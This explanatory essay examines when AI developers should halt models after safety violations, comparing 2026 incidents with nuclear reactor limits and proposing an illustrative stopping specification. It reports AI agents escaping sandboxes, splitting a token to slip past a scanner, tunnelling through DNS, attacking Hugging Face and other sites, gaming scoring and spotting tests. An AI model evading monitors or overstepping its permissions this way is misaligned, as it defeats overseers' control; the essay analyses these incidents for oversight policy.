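OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work unattended for very long periods. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack. It instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token to reach other systems' private solutions, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running.

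A rule about individual actions could easily miss the second case, because each step may look acceptable. OpenAI suspended staff access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

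Those judgements are open to question. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. The NRC rates a reactor fault by how much it raised the risk of an accident, even if none followed. On that basis, both actions might have scored higher.

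OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored limited access. A day after publishing that report, it disclosed that its models had broken into another company during other runs. Its monitoring had focused on staff use and the main training runs, but the attack came from an evaluation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with certain safeguards disabled (OpenAI, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other set up a message board, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

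Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission a month before on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. If a written limit had required a halt at the second unauthorised connection, staff would not have needed to foresee the attack to stop the evaluation.

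OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which came in stages. The company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let workloads back one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held its largest planned run until 28 August and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after that.

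Part of this response was prompted by a model's possible abilities rather than by any violation. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It tightened its rules because it could not show that tighter ones were unnecessary, whereas the strict rule at Davis-Besse applied only once someone had confirmed a leak.

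### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, and a filter blocked the request. The agent then found that the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones, could still reach the internet. It used this route to ask the chatbot a test question, received the answer "The capital of France is Paris", and sent 18 more questions.

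The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI abandoned the model and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that news of the wider pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In its own report, OpenAI gave the DNS gap as the reason. The company said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

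OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after what it called an 11-day pause, counted from the day it stopped the affected run. It had used teams of its own agents to attack the sandboxes, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

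This was a serious test, but OpenAI set the condition, ran the test and judged the result. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

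The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Taken literally, this would allow a more capable model to misbehave more, whereas nuclear reactors do not get looser safety limits for producing more electricity.

### Anthropic's suspensions

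Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake, and the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

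Before restarting its internal evaluations, Anthropic installed a classifier that flags escape attempts, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to measures such as sealed sandboxes and live monitoring. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

Anthropic had used two other kinds of halt earlier in the year. In February, it found a model learning to fool its scoring system, so it discarded three days of training and returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each only after fixing it. It also admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments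 in use.

No violation prompted the November suspension. Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help research their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is a fixed time limit, but it delays a use of the models rather than ending one.

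### Whether developers set a number

None of these statements sets a number of violations at which a company must stop training or withdraw a model, so stopping every copy remains a matter of judgement. The tolerance can be zero for a single task, since Anthropic's classifier ends the task at the first flagged attempt.

OpenAI's August statement contains the closest equivalent to a completion time. If its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff who cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false "are expected to pause the activity". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when a halt only causes some delay. If the alert on 20 September was of this kind, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours, which would itself be a violation under a reactor licence.

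Monitoring must also be fast enough for the limit to be effective. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something, so an agent could run for an hour before anyone had to stop it. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### What the measured rates mean

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). If the actions had been independent, they would have occurred in about 18 runs, so one unsanctioned action seems to make another more likely. Runs are therefore a better unit for a threshold than actions.

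The agents were trying to break into a simulated network. They had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it, which AISI considered a possible cause of what happened. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. In one, it reused a digital key that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. AISI found that the model had not escaped its sandbox or caused real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

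Other measurements give very different figures:

| Measurement | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs | Internet on, hacking tasks |
| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts on forbidden targets in 56% of tests | Simulation, very hard tasks, no production safeguards |
| OpenAI's test of Astra | No attempts | The same kind of simulation |
| Anthropic's review of past evaluations | Three organisations breached in 141,000 runs | Internet mostly off |

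The rates differ by a factor of more than 20,000, largely because they measure different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only successful breaches, and most of the runs it reviewed had no internet connection. A customer's agent fixing a web page might exceed its instructions far less often than 8% of the time, but its rate cannot be estimated from these tests, which are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Even then, OpenAI's zero for Astra covers only one kind of temptation, and a few weeks later the company shelved the next version over unauthorised behaviour.

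The choice of unit can also change a count greatly. In October 2026, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. In three hours, Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a test address and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). A regulator could count this as one incident, about 40 misbehaving agents or tens of thousands of violations.

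Violation counts also depend on disclosure. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google reported this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Powers to stop a model from outside

The US government used export-control law to force the main model withdrawal of 2026. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez recounts that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method.

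Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. Under Article 79, national authorities can require the operator of a non-compliant AI system to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. When the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, those systems will also need a stop button "or a similar procedure".

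None of these provisions sets a number of violations at which withdrawal becomes compulsory. They also apply mainly to products on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally, so an order to take a model off the market would have done little to stop them.

Perez argues that lawmakers have treated stopping as a technical feature when the harder problem is institutional. A law needs to specify who may stop a system, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. He reviewed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that seven had binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation could resume, whereas reactor specifications cover most of these questions in advance.

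He also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. About 80% of the 1,213 he kept involved no stop. This probably overstates how often people fail to intervene, because a system that someone stops before it does harm may never be reported. More usefully, he found that where a stop was possible but absent, agents mostly lacked a technical means of interruption, while economic and informational harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional one.

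### Thresholds for escalating incidents

Several laws require companies to report serious incidents. Reporting is a weaker response than a halt, but it also needs a threshold. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Under both laws, in most cases, harm must occur before a company has to report. According to the paper, SB 53's numerical thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. An agent that escaped its sandbox and harmed nobody would fall far below these thresholds, although SB 53 separately covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls.

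The researchers propose eight criteria. Loss of developer control would trigger escalation at once, whether or not harm followed. Smaller incidents with the same cause would count together, and near misses would lead to an alert. When the researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. An alleged plot to make the poison ricin was among those discarded. The test is modest because it covers only ten incidents, which the researchers chose themselves.

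For harms that never stop entirely, such as psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and escalating when it rises abnormally. They borrow this from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a tolerance. EU rules for financial companies already set numerical thresholds for computer failures, including failures that affect more than 100,000 clients or last longer than 24 hours. A similar rule for AI agents could count unauthorised actions per thousand tasks, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as an unauthorised action.

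OpenAI has asked California for a related extension of SB 53. Its *Pacing our model development* calls for mandatory monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, the stages where the 2026 attacks began.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A reactor can run briefly with one generator out of service because it has another. A second copy of a model is not a comparable backup because it has the same defects and may fail at the same moment. At Hugging Face, more than half the agents joined the attack. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so a monitor could also be a model and share a blind spot with the agent it watches.

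Models change much faster than reactors. Each round of training produces a somewhat different system, so last month's clean record is weak evidence about the new version. But a developer that restarted the count of violations with every version could erase a bad record by retraining. Returning to an earlier saved copy, as Anthropic did in February, avoids this problem because it restores the exact system that existed before the fault, which no reactor owner can do.

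Repairs are also harder to check. Engineers can test whether a network gap is closed, but the model may still tend to look for gaps. OpenAI abandoned the model from 20 September even though its scoring had already penalised the behaviour correctly. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not shown misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed.

Anthropic has some evidence about where such tendencies come from. It trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's ordinary models did. Removing such environments from training should therefore help future models, but it would not necessarily fix a model that had already learned from them.

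Unlike a generator, an agent can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. The agent in the September incident guessed which public benchmark its task came from. When Epoch AI's attackers were moved to a local copy of the website, some recognised the substitution and found the real server. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models may have mistaken the real internet for a simulation, even after seeing signs that it was real. A thousand clean tests are much weaker evidence if the model might behave differently outside them, and nobody knows how much to discount the results.

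AI has no accepted counterpart to core damage frequency, so developers cannot calculate a risk budget for a faulty model. A time limit can still be useful without that calculation. The NRC set its 72-hour limit for a broken generator by judgement, and the limit helped because it forced a decision. OpenAI's staff had no comparable deadline, or at least none that made them stop, when they saw agents using the message board.

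Halting a training run is also safer than halting a reactor, because a stopped model gives off no decay heat and the main harm is usually delay. That favours stricter limits than a power station could operate under, although customers who depend on an agent for urgent work would suffer more than a delay. The halt must still be complete. As Perez points out, stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere, and an agent that has opened outside accounts needs its access revoked as well.

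### An illustrative specification for a coding agent

The specification below is an illustration written for this reference, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. It applies to an agent that writes software for a company whose staff start 1,000 sessions with it a day. The limiting condition is that the agent acts only on the systems its task covers and that a working monitor checks every action.

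| Rule | Deviation | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe trigger | One attempt to defeat a security control or hide an action, successful or not | Stop the session and revoke its access; stop every copy unless reviewers prove the alert false | Immediately for the session, 30 minutes for the copies |
| Counted limit | Lesser unauthorised actions in three of the last 10,000 sessions | Require human approval for every action that changes anything | 1 hour |
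| Time limit | A known sandbox gap that no agent has used | Cut network access, then close the gap or stop the agent | Immediately for the network, 24 hours for the repair |
| Lost monitoring | The monitor fails or cannot see some actions | Pause every session | 10 minutes |

If a severe trigger caused the suspension, someone outside the product team would have to authorise the restart, as the NRC does after a reactor breaches a safety limit. If lost monitoring caused it, the monitor would have to catch all 29 planted violations in a test. A monitor that detected only 90% of violations would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29, provided the planted violations were as hard to spot as real ones.

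The severe trigger counts blocked attempts because they reveal the same tendency as successful ones. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's August measures, applies this reasoning to every attempt. Under this rule, the agent that used DNS on 20 September would have had its session ended immediately, and the other copies would have been stopped within half an hour unless reviewers had proved the alert false.

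The counted limit applies to behaviour such as trying to connect to a colleague's machine without good reason. If one session in 10,000 is a tolerable rate, an agent at that rate has about an 8% chance of reaching the limit in any 10,000 sessions, which here take ten days. The resulting few false alarms a year would be acceptable because the response is to require human approval, not to halt the agent. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would need a longer window, because it would otherwise reach the limit by chance almost daily.

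Some cases would still need judgement. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Because the scripts were meant to conceal the copying, a cautious reviewer would treat them as a severe trigger until someone could explain why the agent wrote them. A narrow reading would put the case under the counted limit because the agent never tried to use them.
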